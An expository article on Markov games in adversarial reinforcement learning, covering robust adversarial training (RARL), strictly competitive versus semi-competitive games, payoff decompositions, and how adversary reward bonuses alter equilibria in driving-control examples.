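# Strictly competitive and semi-competitive Markov games for training robust agents

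## Markov games and training against an adversary

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that lead to higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Such policies often fail when conditions change. One remedy is to train a second policy alongside the first to disturb it. Researchers call the first policy the protagonist and the second the adversary. They model the pair as a Markov game, a process in which two or more players act at each step, and the current state and their actions determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. The game is strictly competitive, or zero-sum, if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. It is semi-competitive, or nonzero-sum, if the players oppose each other but at least one also has another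 objective.

Suppose a policy for driving a car is trained in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. It takes in the car's position, heading and speed and outputs steering and acceleration commands. The simulated steering responds exactly as commanded, and the simulated road is dry. In the real world, the wheels may turn a little less than commanded and the road may be wet, so the policy may fail. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) traces such failures to two causes: the physics of a simulator never quite matches the real world, and real-world training is so expensive and dangerous that it covers few conditions.

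Ordinary training does little about rare failures, because it maximises an average. Take some made-up numbers. The car will meet one hundred equally likely combinations of steering and road. Policy A earns 100 in ninety-nine of them and crashes in the last, for a reward of 0. Policy B drives more slowly and earns 98 in all hundred. A averages 99 and B averages 98, so the training procedure prefers A, crash included. (If the hundredth combination never occurs in the simulator, A looks better still.)

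Pinto and colleagues start from a different target, the conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst fraction of conditions. Over the worst 5 per cent, A's score is the mean of one 0 and four 100s, which is 80, while B's is still 98. Finding the worst conditions is hard. A designer can list parameters that might differ, such as mass and friction, and sample many combinations of them, but Pinto and colleagues consider it infeasible to list everything that might differ, so they train an adversary to search for the bad conditions.

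### The parts of a Markov game

The paper *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets up car control as a two-player game with these components, apart from a starting state:

- A set of states $S$. A state holds whatever matters for what happens next, such as the car's position, heading and speed.
- Two action sets, $A_1$ for the protagonist and $A_2$ for the adversary. The protagonist sets the acceleration and the steering angle; the adversary might add a small error to that angle.
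- Transition probabilities $P$. Given the state and both actions, these are the odds of each possible next state. The same steering command leads to a different spot on the road if the disturbance is different.
- Two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, one per player. The protagonist might earn points for keeping to its lane and lose many for a collision.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value.

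Both players see the state and act at the same moment. Write $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's; each gives, for every state, the probabilities of that player's actions. The protagonist's return is its expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$J_1(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r_1(s_t, a_t, b_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions at step $t$. The adversary's return $J_2$ has the same form with $r_2$ in place of $r_1$. Both policies appear inside the brackets, so a way of driving has no score of its own, only a score against some particular pattern of disturbances.

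A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. If the adversary always pulls the steering two degrees to the left, the protagonist's best response is to drive as usual but steer two degrees further to the right. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither the protagonist nor the adversary can earn more by changing only its own policy. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a discounted game with finitely many states and actions has at least one equilibrium and may have several. A car's speed and steering angle vary continuously, so this result does not directly cover the driving example.

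The Markov game model is older than reinforcement learning. Shapley (1953) introduced it in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's model, two players move through a finite number of positions. At each position, they independently pick a number, and the second player pays the first an amount that depends on the position and the two numbers. The position and numbers also determine the probabilities that the game stops or moves to another position. Shapley proved that every starting position has a value, an average gain that the first player can guarantee as closely as it likes and the second can prevent it from exceeding. He also showed that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

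Shapley's game is zero-sum because one player pays the other. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink later showed that an equilibrium in memoryless strategies also exists in games with any number of players and arbitrary rewards.

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought Markov games into machine learning. His general definition gives every agent its own reward function, but he worked only with two agents whose goals are exactly opposed. He wrote that this restriction simplifies the mathematics but leaves out phenomena such as cooperation.

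Littman trained four policies for a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action, and two with minimax-Q, his variant that plans for the opponent's most damaging reply. All four won over 99 per cent of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent of games against their challengers, while the Q-learning policies won none.

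Much of that collapse happened because Q-learning produces policies that always take the same action in the same state, and in this soccer game every fixed attack has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies could randomise and in theory should have broken even. Littman took the shortfall as a sign that a million steps of training had not been enough. For both kinds of policy, a near-perfect record against an ordinary opponent did not predict performance against a determined one.

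### Turning a disturbance into a player

Driving on a wet road, unlike soccer, has no built-in opponent, so the designer has to invent one. Pinto and colleagues took the idea from $H_\infty$ control, which designs controllers for the worst disturbance within some bound. They treat an error in the simulator as an extra force that the simulator left out. High friction, for instance, amounts to an additional force at the points of contact, directed against the motion. In the car, steering that responds too weakly is the same as perfect steering plus a small input in the wrong direction.

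Once the disturbance is an input, the designer can let a second player's policy choose it and reward that policy when the protagonist fails. Zhang and colleagues describe the uncertainty as a "fictitious opponent", and the protagonist's policy at the Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game has the best worst-case return.

That worst case includes only what the adversary can do, so the limits on its actions determine what "robust" means. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to set these limits. Pinto and colleagues restrict the action set $A_2$ so that the adversary can push only at certain points and with limited force. The other method mixes the protagonist's action $a$ with the adversary's action $b$ and carries out $(1-\delta)a + \delta b$ for some small $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$,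 if the protagonist steers 5 degrees right and the adversary steers 20 degrees left, the result is $4.5 - 2 = 2.5$ degrees right.

A policy that withstands every such mixture is robust to errors in its own commands, and to changes in the car or the road that act like those errors. To also cover a second car that brakes without warning, the designer would have to add that braking to the game as a separate action. Pinto and colleagues point out that, because the adversary operates in a simulator, it can have powers that the protagonist lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction or the robot's mass.

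The size of the limit on the adversary's force matters as much as the kind of limit. With no force, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. With too much, the adversary can stop the protagonist from ever completing the task, so the protagonist learns nothing. Between these extremes, Pinto and colleagues treat the maximum force as playing the same role as the percentile in conditional value at risk, since increasing it exposes the protagonist to worse cases. This is only an analogy, because the adversary can change its force during a drive, while a fault such as a worn tyre stays the same. An adversary that can push left and then right a second later, choosing whichever does more harm, can make the task harder than any fixed change to the car would.

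### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

The method of Pinto and colleagues, RARL for short, makes the game zero-sum. If the protagonist receives $r$ at some step, the adversary receives $-r$. Computing an equilibrium exactly is out of reach for tasks of this size, since the cost grows exponentially with the number of actions, so RARL trains the two policies in turns:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
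2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in the simulator with both policies acting, record the states, the protagonist's actions and its rewards, and adjust the protagonist's parameters to raise its return. Do this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist and update the adversary in the same way, with its own actions and the reward $-r$.
4. Return to step 2, and continue for a set number of rounds.

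While one policy is frozen, it is part of the other's environment, so any single-agent algorithm can update the other policy. Pinto and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which improves a policy in steps of limited size. Alternating the updates is meant to prevent overfitting. If a steering error always pulls left, the protagonist can learn only to lean right, a habit the adversary can exploit on its next turn. However, the alternation is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and three years later Kamalaruban and colleagues still described training such games as an open challenge.

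Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated bodies from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test tasks, against a baseline of TRPO with no adversary. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starts. The table gives the average reward, with its standard deviation, of the best policy from each method.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
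| InvertedPendulum (balance a pole on a cart) | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three-link body in fluid) | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

These scores measure nominal performance, meaning performance in ordinary conditions with no adversary. RARL's best policy is about 7 per cent ahead on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent ahead on Walker2d, level on the pendulum, and about 1 per cent behind on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL is ahead on the four harder tasks, including the two where its best policy trails. On Hopper, the benefit seems to come from fewer bad training runs rather than a better best run, which fits the much smaller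 spread between runs that Pinto and colleagues report there. The result is still surprising, since one might expect training against an adversary to reduce performance in ordinary conditions.

They then tested robustness in two ways. First, they froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, much as Littman had done with his challengers. The RARL policies held up better, but Pinto and colleagues note that those policies had trained against similar adversaries and the baseline had not. Second, in a more telling test, they trained both methods at the standard values and then changed the mass of the body, the friction of the ground, or both. As friction moved away from its training value, the baseline's rewards fell sharply and RARL's fell less. RARL also did better when the mass changed. The adversary had only applied forces, so some of what the protagonist learned from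 being pushed carried over to a heavier torso and a more slippery floor, as Pinto and colleagues had hypothesized.

The experiment compared RARL only with a baseline that met no disturbances during training. The gains could therefore come from having an opponent with exactly opposite rewards, or from practising on any reasonably hard disturbance. Pinto and colleagues argue that a learned adversary should beat random pushes because it seeks out the protagonist's weak points. The adversary they trained does look purposeful, since it pushes to increase the tilt when the pole is already tilting, but they did not compare it with random pushes.

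Suppose a car's reward $r_1$ combines speed, comfort, lane-keeping and a penalty for collisions. Reversing its sign rewards the adversary for causing a jerky ride as well as a crash, and within its force limit the adversary has no incentive to choose a mild, plausible disturbance over a violent one. Several papers on driving therefore change the training objectives. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* adds a cooperative part to the adversary's reward. *ARC* (2021) adds an auxiliary loss to the protagonist's training so that it keeps its ability to drive normally. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) separates the adversary's objective from the protagonist's, so that the adversary concentrates on causing safety-critical events.

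Each of these changes gives up the zero-sum game, the case that Shapley solved and Littman chose for its simplicity. After years of work on the general case, Littman was still not sure, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, that it can be "meaningfully solved". Any benefit from the extra objective must therefore be weighed against this difficulty when deciding whether the adversary's reward needs to be the exact negative of the protagonist's.

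## Strictly competitive and semi-competitive games defined

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add to zero, which depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If the winner scores ½ and the loser −½, the game is zero-sum. Multiplying Alice's scores by 100 doesn't change either player's best replies, but the payoffs then add to 49.5 when the coins match and −49.5 when they differ. The essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* uses a similar example to argue that adding two players' payoffs means little without a rule for comparing them. A definition that ignores the units has to depend on whether each payoff rises or falls.

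### Strict competition

*A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines these games in terms of mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action, such as driving fast 70 per cent of the time and slowly 30 per cent. A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their mixed strategies, one player's expected payoff rises and the other's falls, or both stay the same.

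To put this in symbols, let the table $A$ hold the protagonist's payoffs, with a row for each of its actions and a column for each of the adversary's. Let $-B$ hold the adversary's payoffs. If the players choose with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the protagonist expects $x^{T}Ay$ and the adversary $-x^{T}By$. Now compare any two such pairs of strategies, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$. Strict competition means that the differences

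$$x^{T}Ay - x'^{T}Ay' \quad\text{and}\quad x^{T}By - x'^{T}By'$$

are both positive, both negative or both zero. Adler and colleagues prove that this happens only if

$$B = \lambda A + \mu U, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $U$ is a table filled with ones. The adversary's payoff is then the protagonist's payoff times a negative number, plus a constant. In other words, every strictly competitive game is a zero-sum game in different units. In the matching pennies game with Alice's scores multiplied by 100, $\lambda$ is 1/100 and $\mu$ is 0.

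Game theorists relied on this result long before anyone published a proof. According to *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024), Luce and Raiffa appealed to it in 1957 to justify studying only zero-sum games, and Aumann stated it in 1987. One reason may be that a quick argument makes it look obvious. Each outcome can be plotted as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. If randomising can produce every average of these points, the averages fill in the shape between them. Any shape with an interior has room to move up and to the right, which helps both players, and only a straight line sloping downwards rules this out.

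This argument works if the players can randomise together, for instance by following the same coin toss. In an ordinary game they randomise independently, and independent choices cannot produce every average. If each player tosses its own coin, they cannot split their time between two opposite corners of the table without also landing in the other two. Adler and colleagues needed a proof that uses only independent choices. They give two, one of them algebraic. The other goes like this:

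1. Rescale $A$ and $B$ so that the lowest entry in each is 0 and the highest is 1. This does not affect whether the game is strictly competitive.
2. Show that $A$ and $B$ reach 1 in the same cells. If $A$ reached 1 in a cell where $B$ did not, then moving from there to a cell where $B$ is 1 would raise $B$ without raising $A$, which the definition forbids. The same reasoning applies to the zeros. So in one cell both tables hold 1, and in another both hold 0.
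3. Suppose that the tables still differ somewhere. Take the cell where the gap $B - A$ is largest in size, and call it the worst cell.
4. Let each player choose its action from the 1-cell with probability $p$ and its action from the 0-cell with probability $1-p$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the expected value in $A$ moves continuously from 0 to 1. At some $p$ it equals the entry of $A$ in the worst cell.
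5. At that $p$, the mixture and the worst cell have the same value in $A$, so they must also have the same value in $B$. The average gap over the mixture therefore equals the gap in the worst cell.
6. That is impossible. The mixture gives some weight to the 1-cell, where the gap is zero, so its average gap must be smaller than the largest one. The tables cannot differ.

### Why the definition needs mixed strategies

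Raiffa's 1953 definition is looser because it compares only pure strategies, which are single actions chosen with certainty. In the constructed example below, the protagonist drives a car fast or slowly, and an adversary pushes it either on a bend or on a straight. Each cell gives the protagonist's payoff first and the adversary's second.

| | Push on the bend | Push on the straight |
|---|---|---|
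| Drive fast | 0, 10 | 3, 0 |
| Drive slowly | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The two players rank the four cells in exactly opposite orders, so the game meets the pure-strategy condition. Suppose the car drives slowly and the adversary pushes on the bend, giving the protagonist 1 and the adversary 2. If the car instead drives fast and the adversary tosses a coin to decide where to push, the protagonist's expected payoff rises to $(0+3)/2 = 1.5$ and the adversary's to $(10+0)/2 = 5$. Both gain, so the game is not strictly competitive.

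The crash in the top left cell causes this because the adversary gains far more from it, relative to the other outcomes, than the protagonist loses. A designer could create the same mismatch by adding a large crash bonus to the adversary's reward without changing the protagonist's. In adversarial training, it matters whether a game passes only the pure test, because the policies usually randomise and the training procedure works with expected returns, though Adler and colleagues dismiss the class of games that pass only this test as "of no interest".

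Their theorem covers games with finitely many actions, so it doesn't apply when an action is continuous, such as a steering angle. Khan and colleagues extend the result to any game in which mixtures of strategies are also strategies and both payoffs are linear in each player's mixture when the other's is fixed. A Markov game fits this description if each player draws a complete policy at random at the start of the episode and keeps it throughout. In the notation of the previous section, the game is then strictly competitive exactly when there are constants $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu$ such that $J_2 = -\lambda J_1 + \mu$ for every pair of policies.

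This condition applies to returns over whole episodes, so adding a constant to the reward at each step can break it. Suppose a designer adds 1 to the adversary's reward at every step. If all episodes last equally long, all of the adversary's returns rise by the same amount and the game stays strictly competitive. But many driving simulators end the episode at a crash. An adversary that causes an early crash then loses the bonuses for the remaining steps, so it has a reason to keep the car on the road, and the game is generally no longer strictly competitive.

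### Where "semi-competitive" comes from

Research on robust training still usually starts from the zero-sum case. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) defines the adversary's reward as the negative of the protagonist's, as Pinto and colleagues did when they introduced RARL nine years earlier.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call this case "strictly competitive" and contrast it with a "semi-competitive or nonzero-sum" game in which the adversary receives

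$$r_2 = -r_1 + r_c.$$

They call $r_c$ a cooperative reward. Their adversary adds one disturbance to the car's acceleration and another to its steering. At each step, it earns 3 points for each disturbance that stays below its limit, so $r_c$ is 0, 3 or 6. This reward is meant to make the adversary weigh the harm it causes against the force it uses.

*A fuzzy constraint based model for bilateral multi-issue negotiations in semi-competitive environments* (Luo, Jennings and colleagues, 2003) had already used the word "semi-competitive" elsewhere in AI, for trading agents that each want the best deal for themselves but also look for offers the other side would like better. Both of those agents gain from a deal. The cooperation in the driving game is less direct, since $r_c$ depends only on the size of the adversary's own disturbances. The adversary earns nothing extra when the car drives well,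 but it has a reason to choose mild disturbances, which are easier for the car to handle.

In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden define "semi-competitive" more broadly. They call a Markov game strictly competitive if the agents compete directly and semi-competitive if the agents "have additional objectives". This also covers games like theirs, where the protagonist has an extra objective. Their protagonist starts as a policy trained to imitate an expert driver, and during adversarial training they penalize it for acting differently from that original policy.

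Both papers treat "semi-competitive" as another word for "nonzero-sum", which is too broad. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the general-sum setting puts no restriction on how the players' goals relate. For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow lane. If both drivers pull over to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and earn 1 each. Otherwise they block each other and earn 0. This game is nonzero-sum because the payoffs do not cancel, but the drivers want exactly the same thing. A nonzero-sum game can also be strictly competitive, as matching pennies is when Alice's scores are multiplied by 100.

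Additional objectives alone do not make a game semi-competitive. If a designer gives the protagonist 1 point for a smooth ride and takes 1 point from the adversary for the same ride, both players have an additional objective, but the game is still zero-sum. An additional objective makes a game semi-competitive only if the players remain opposed over some main outcome, such as a crash, and the new reward term breaks the fixed relation between their returns.

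### A common part and a competitive part

One way to see what an added objective does is to split the game in two. For any payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$, define

$$c = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{2}, \qquad z = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{2}.$$

Then $u_1 = c + z$ and $u_2 = c - z$. Both players receive the common part $c$, as if they were a team. The competitive part $z$ is a zero-sum game.

Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Cooperation and Competition in Strategic Games with Private Information*, used this split to work out fair agreements between players who can sign contracts and pay each other. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they wrote that some people seemed to have known of the split earlier, but that they knew of no published version.

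*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives an example in which two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first number in each pair is the first vendor's payoff.

| First vendor, second vendor | Payoffs | Common part | Competitive part |
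|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Without a contract, both vendors go to the beach and earn $400 in total. Kalai and Kalai's solution, the cooperative-competitive or "coco" value, adds the best outcome of the common part, $340 each, to the minimax value of the competitive part, which is $100 for the first vendor and −$100 for the second. The first vendor therefore gets $440 and the second gets $240. They reach these amounts if the second vendor goes to the airport and the first pays it $160 from the beach earnings. A protagonist and an adversary in a simulator make no such payments, so the coco value is not a target for training them. However, their rewards can still be split directly into common and competitive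 parts, since the split needs no contract.

In the driving game of Ma and colleagues, with $r_2 = -r_1 + r_c$, the two parts are

$$c = \frac{r_c}{2}, \qquad z = r_1 - \frac{r_c}{2}.$$

Suppose the protagonist earns 2 at some step. If both disturbances are at their limits, $r_c$ is 0, so the common part is 0 and the competitive part is 2. The adversary then loses 2, as in a zero-sum game. If both disturbances are mild, $r_c$ is 6, so the common part is 3 and the competitive part is −1. The protagonist still earns $3 - 1 = 2$, but the adversary now earns $3 + 1 = 4$. Although $c$ counts as common, the protagonist never receives any of the cooperative reward, because the half of $r_c$ included in $c$ is subtracted in $z$.

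The same calculation works for *ARC* if we treat its training losses as payoffs. The adversary minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}$, and the protagonist maximises $\mathcal{L} - \lambda\mathcal{L}_D$, where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the difference between the protagonist's action and the original policy's action, and $\lambda$ is now the weight on this difference. The common part is $-\lambda\mathcal{L}_D/2$, which is zero when the protagonist acts exactly as it did before adversarial training and falls as its actions differ more.

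### Why the common part does not measure conflict

A game with a larger competitive part $z$ relative to its common part is not necessarily more competitive, because rescaling one player's scores changes the relative sizes of the two parts. In matching pennies with scores of ½ and −½, the common part is zero. If Alice's scores are multiplied by 100, a match gives her 50 and Bob −0.5, so the common part of that outcome is 24.75 and the competitive part is 25.25. By this measure the game looks about half cooperative, although neither player can gain unless the other loses.

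Kalai and Kalai avoid the problem by assuming that both players' payoffs are in money, so that a dollar counts the same for each. Simulator rewards have no shared unit. The designer chooses the weight of every term, and doubling the protagonist's reward changes the common part without changing which policies are best for the protagonist.

*Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) contains a less obvious case. It splits a three-by-three game into a zero-sum table $\mathbf{Z}$ and a coordination table $\mathbf{C}$. The coordination table equals one quarter of $\mathbf{Z}$ plus terms that each depend on only one player's action. Without those terms, the first player's payoff table is $\tfrac{5}{4}\mathbf{Z}$ and the second's is $-\tfrac{3}{4}\mathbf{Z}$, so the apparent shared interest in $\mathbf{C}$ only changes the scale of their opposed payoffs.

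A better check allows for the players' scores being in different units. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) describes a way to find a zero-sum game with the same equilibria as the original, if one exists. The method looks for a positive number $\gamma$ such that the table $\gamma u_1 + u_2$ is the sum of a term that depends only on the row and a term that depends only on the column. For matching pennies with Alice's larger scores, $\gamma = 1/100$ makes every entry in this table zero.

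This check admits more games than strict competition does. Suppose the adversary in a one-step zero-sum game also receives 5 points whenever the protagonist drives slowly. The players choose simultaneously, so the adversary cannot influence the protagonist's speed, and its best responses stay the same. But some changes in strategy may now help both players, so the game may no longer be strictly competitive. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) calls a game whose payoffs sum to zero an "exact" zero-sum game. Its wider class of zero-sum games also includes those with added payments that the recipient cannot affect.

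### Near-zero-sum games

Luo, Stich and Chatterjee (2025), in *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games*, use the split to define a class between zero-sum and general games. A game is $\delta$-near-zero-sum if the slope of the common part changes by at most $\delta$ for each unit of distance that the players' strategies move, however large the common part is. They also require the common part to be concave in both players' strategies jointly, and the competitive part to be concave in the first player's strategy and convex in the second's.

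At $\delta = 0$, the common part is flat or has a constant slope. These games need not be zero-sum, but Luo, Stich and Chatterjee show that each has the same equilibrium as a zero-sum game. As $\delta$ grows, the class widens until it includes every game with the required shape. They introduced the class because their algorithm can find an equilibrium faster when $\delta$ is small.

One of their examples is a bet with a fee. If the loser pays 100 and a betting site keeps 2 per cent, the winner receives 98, so the common part is −1 and the competitive part is 99 in the winner's favour. Another is a competition in which the players also have a small incentive to cooperate. A penalty on the adversary's force would be similar. If the adversary loses $k d^2$ for a disturbance of size $d$, the common part is $-kd^2/2$, whose slope changes by $k$ per unit of $d$. This gives $\delta = k$, so doubling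 $k$ doubles the distance from a zero-sum game.

This measure also depends on the units of the payoffs, because multiplying one player's payoffs by 100 changes the curvature of the common part. It does not apply directly to either driving method. The cooperative reward in Ma and colleagues' game drops from 3 to 0 when a disturbance reaches its limit, and the penalty in *ARC* has a sharp corner where the protagonist's action equals the original policy's. Neither term has a slope that changes gradually with the actions, so no value of $\delta$ fits them.

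## When an added objective changes the players' best strategies

A designer who adds an objective needs to know whether a zero-sum game would have trained the same protagonist. In a game with a single step, it often would. Suppose the protagonist earns $u(a,b)$ when it takes action $a$ and the adversary takes action $b$. The adversary receives the negative of that, plus a bonus $c(b)$:

$$u_1 = u(a,b), \qquad u_2 = -u(a,b) + c(b).$$

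The bonus is an own-action term, meaning it depends only on the action of the player who receives it. With the bonus, the two payoffs no longer sum to zero. Subtracting the bonus from the protagonist's payoff, which becomes $u(a,b) - c(b)$, makes them sum to zero again. For any given $b$, this lowers the payoff of every action $a$ by the same amount, so the protagonist's best response stays the same. The adversary's payoff does not change. The semi-competitive game therefore has the same best responses and equilibria as the zero-sum game with payoff $u - c(b)$.

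In a constructed example, a car drives fast or slowly while the adversary pushes it mildly or strongly. The table gives the protagonist's payoff.

| | Mild push | Strong push |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 4 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 2 | 1 |

With no bonus, the adversary always pushes strongly, so the protagonist drives slowly and earns 1. If the adversary gets 3 points for a mild push, it prefers that push against a slow car, where it earns $-2+3=1$ instead of $-1$. Against a fast car it still prefers the strong push, which earns it 0 instead of $-4+3=-1$. At the equilibrium, the protagonist drives fast two thirds of the time and the adversary pushes mildly one third of the time. If the protagonist has to pay the 3 points, the game is zero-sum, and its payoffs against a mild push fall to 1 for driving fast and −1 for driving slowly. The equilibrium probabilities stay the same, so the bonus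 makes the car drive fast more often whether or not the game is zero-sum.

The same argument applies to a penalty on the protagonist's own action. If harsh steering lowers the protagonist's payoff by $k(a)$, adding $k(a)$ to the adversary's payoff makes the game zero-sum. The adversary does not choose $a$, so this addition does not change its best response. With both terms, the equivalent zero-sum game has payoff $u - k(a) - c(b)$.

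Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, introduced the general class of games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Under their definition, as *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* states it, two games are strategically equivalent if, against every opponent strategy, each player ranks its own mixed strategies the same way in both games. This holds exactly when one game can be obtained from the other by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding amounts that the player cannot influence. Moulin and Vial showed that strategically zero-sum games are the ones in which a broad range of schemes for coordinating the players' random choices can never improve on an equilibrium that uses every action.

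Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016) use a narrower definition in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, which allows the added amounts but no rescaling. They show that a two-player game in their class, with finitely many actions, has a convex set of equilibria, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Except in degenerate cases, the game has only one equilibrium. This excludes games such as two cars meeting on a narrow lane, where both can pull over to the left or both to the right. The absence of rival conventions helps players who learn by trial and error.

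### Why the equivalence can fail over several steps

In a Markov game, the adversary collects its bonus at every step, for a total of

$$C(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(b_t)\Big].$$

Each bonus $c(b_t)$ still depends only on the adversary's action, but the adversary chooses that action after seeing the state, which depends partly on the protagonist's earlier actions. The total bonus can therefore depend on the protagonist's policy $\mu$ as well as the adversary's policy $\nu$. If this total is subtracted from the protagonist's return, the protagonist has a new reason to prefer some states to others.

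In a constructed example with two moves, the protagonist first chooses road A or road B. The adversary sees the choice and then picks a mild or a strong disturbance. On road A, the protagonist earns 1 if the disturbance is mild and 0 if it is strong. The corresponding payoffs on road B are 3 and 0.5, so road B is better under either disturbance.

In the zero-sum game without a bonus, the adversary chooses the strong disturbance on both roads, so the protagonist chooses B and earns 0.5. With a bonus of 2 for a mild disturbance, the adversary chooses mild on road A, where it gives up only 1 point of damage to get the bonus. It stays strong on road B, where being mild would give up 2.5 points. The protagonist can now earn 1 on A and only 0.5 on B, so it chooses A, even though A is worse than B under either disturbance.

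If the bonus comes out of the protagonist's reward, the protagonist chooses B. Road A would give it $1-2=-1$, because the adversary would be mild there and trigger the deduction, while road B still gives 0.5. On each road, the adversary has the same incentives in both versions, so the protagonist's choice depends only on whether the bonus is deducted from its reward.

The size of the bonus also matters. When it is exactly 1 or 2.5, the adversary is indifferent on one of the roads, so the protagonist's choice depends on how the adversary breaks the tie. The table shows the other cases in which the bonus is not deducted from the protagonist's reward.

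| Bonus for a mild disturbance | Adversary on A | Adversary on B | Protagonist chooses | Protagonist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | strong | strong | B | 0.5 |
| Between 1 and 2.5 | mild | strong | A | 1 |
| Above 2.5 | mild | mild | B | 3 |

As the bonus increases, the protagonist switches from B to A and then back to B, so a designer cannot assume that a slightly larger bonus has a slightly larger effect. If the bonus is deducted from the protagonist's reward, the protagonist chooses B whatever the bonus's size. The policy that chooses A scores higher in training, but it relies on the adversary being mild, and it earns 0 against a strong disturbance.

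Rescaling the payoffs can't make this game zero-sum. We can treat each complete policy as a single action in a one-step game. An adversary that is mild only on A then receives a bonus of 2 when the protagonist chooses A and nothing when the protagonist chooses B, and these amounts swap if it is mild only on B. The bonus therefore can't be split into one part that depends only on the protagonist's policy and another that depends only on the adversary's. The previous section's test for an equivalent zero-sum game also allows rescaling, but this game fails it at every positive scale.

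The example requires the adversary to respond well on both roads, including the one the protagonist avoids. A Nash equilibrium alone does not require this. With a bonus of 2, there is another equilibrium in which the protagonist chooses B because the adversary would be strong on A. Being strong on A would give the adversary less reward than being mild, but it loses nothing because the protagonist never chooses A. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) excludes such empty threats by requiring each policy to be a best response from every starting state. A training run excludes them only if the protagonist tries A often enough for the adversary to learn that being mild there earns more reward.

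Leonardos and colleagues found a similar difference between single states and whole games in potential games, where one shared function gives how much each player gains by changing its strategy. They constructed Markov games that are potential games in every state but not as a whole, and others that are potential games as a whole even though some states are purely competitive. The difference arises because actions affect which state comes next. One of their sufficient conditions for the whole game to be a potential game is that every state is a potential game and no action affects the transitions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same condition.

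A bonus that depends only on the adversary's own actions leaves the protagonist's best responses unchanged under a weaker condition, which is that the protagonist has no influence on the transitions. The probability of reaching each state then depends only on the adversary, and so does its total bonus. Driving does not meet this condition, because a car's steering and speed determine where it will be a second later. The cooperative reward in the driving game of Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer depends only on the size of the adversary's disturbances, but the one-step argument does not prove that their game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

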